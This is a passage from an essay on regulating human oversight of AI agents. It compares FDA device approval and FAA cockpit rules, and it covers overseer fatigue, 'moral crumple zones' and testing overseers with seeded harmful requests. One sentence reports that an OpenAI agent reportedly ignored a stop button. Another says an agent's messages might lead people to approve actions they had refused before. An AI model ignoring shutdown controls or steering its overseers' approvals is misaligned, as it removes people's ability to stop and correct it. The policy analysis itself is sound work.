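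Updates are a bigger problem because a new model changes an agent's interface even if every button stays the same. The model generates the explanations that users rely on and often determines when the agent asks for permission. By contrast, in one of Fiala and Maiorana's examples, a company improves software that detects lesions in the gut without changing what the doctor sees, so the FDA needs only a summary. Xu also points out that AI output varies, unlike the fixed behaviour of conventional machines, so two people testing the same agent may see different results. A workable rule might require a full test for each new model and shorter tests for smaller changes.

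The company also can't know who all its users will be. A pump's maker can restrict its use to trained nurses, but almost anyone can open a chatbot. If 1% of a service's 500 million users would make a dangerous mistake, that is five million people, and a test with 15 people would probably miss the problem. The company would have to keep adding to the file after release, using complaints and usage records.

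### When the overseer takes the blame

A law that requires a human overseer may mainly provide someone to blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, an article on lessons from aviation, describes a classic study in which even highly motivated people struggled to keep watching for rare events beyond about half an hour. An expert quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* complains that too many people treat oversight as a cure-all.

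Giving overseers more to do can overload them. The pilots' union asked the FAA to favour designs that keep crews actively involved, but the FAA declined to require this for all equipment because it could add too much work. Airlines put artificial faults into simulator training. A regulator could similarly require AI companies to mix harmless imitations of dangerous requests into overseers' work and report how many the overseers catch. If they caught only 14%, the company would find it hard to blame them for missing the rest.

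Critics also say that design rules become outdated quickly, which is a good objection to rules that name a particular feature. A stop button is useless if the agent ignores it, as one of OpenAI's agents reportedly did. The FDA's process has aged better because it tells companies how to look for problems, not what the screen should look like. The aviation rule is also broad, and Cessna warned that officials would disagree about such subjective criteria. The FAA answered that having no criteria causes more disagreement. But lawmakers couldn't simply copy the aviation rule's requirement for "predictable and unambiguous" behaviour, because no current language model fully meets it.

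User tests, audits and delays are hardest on small companies. Cessna worried about waiting for the FAA's few human-factors specialists, and an AI regulator could easily have the same shortage. The EU lets some small companies use simpler quality-management procedures. That is better than exempting them from testing, because a small company's badly designed agent can also empty a customer's bank account.

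The FDA also reduces the burden by letting companies rely on experience with similar products. In one of its examples, a new blood lancet needs no new user testing because it is simple and resembles lancets that have been sold for years. A startup could adopt an approval screen that another company had tested. It would still need a short test with its own model, whose messages might lead people to approve things they had refused before.
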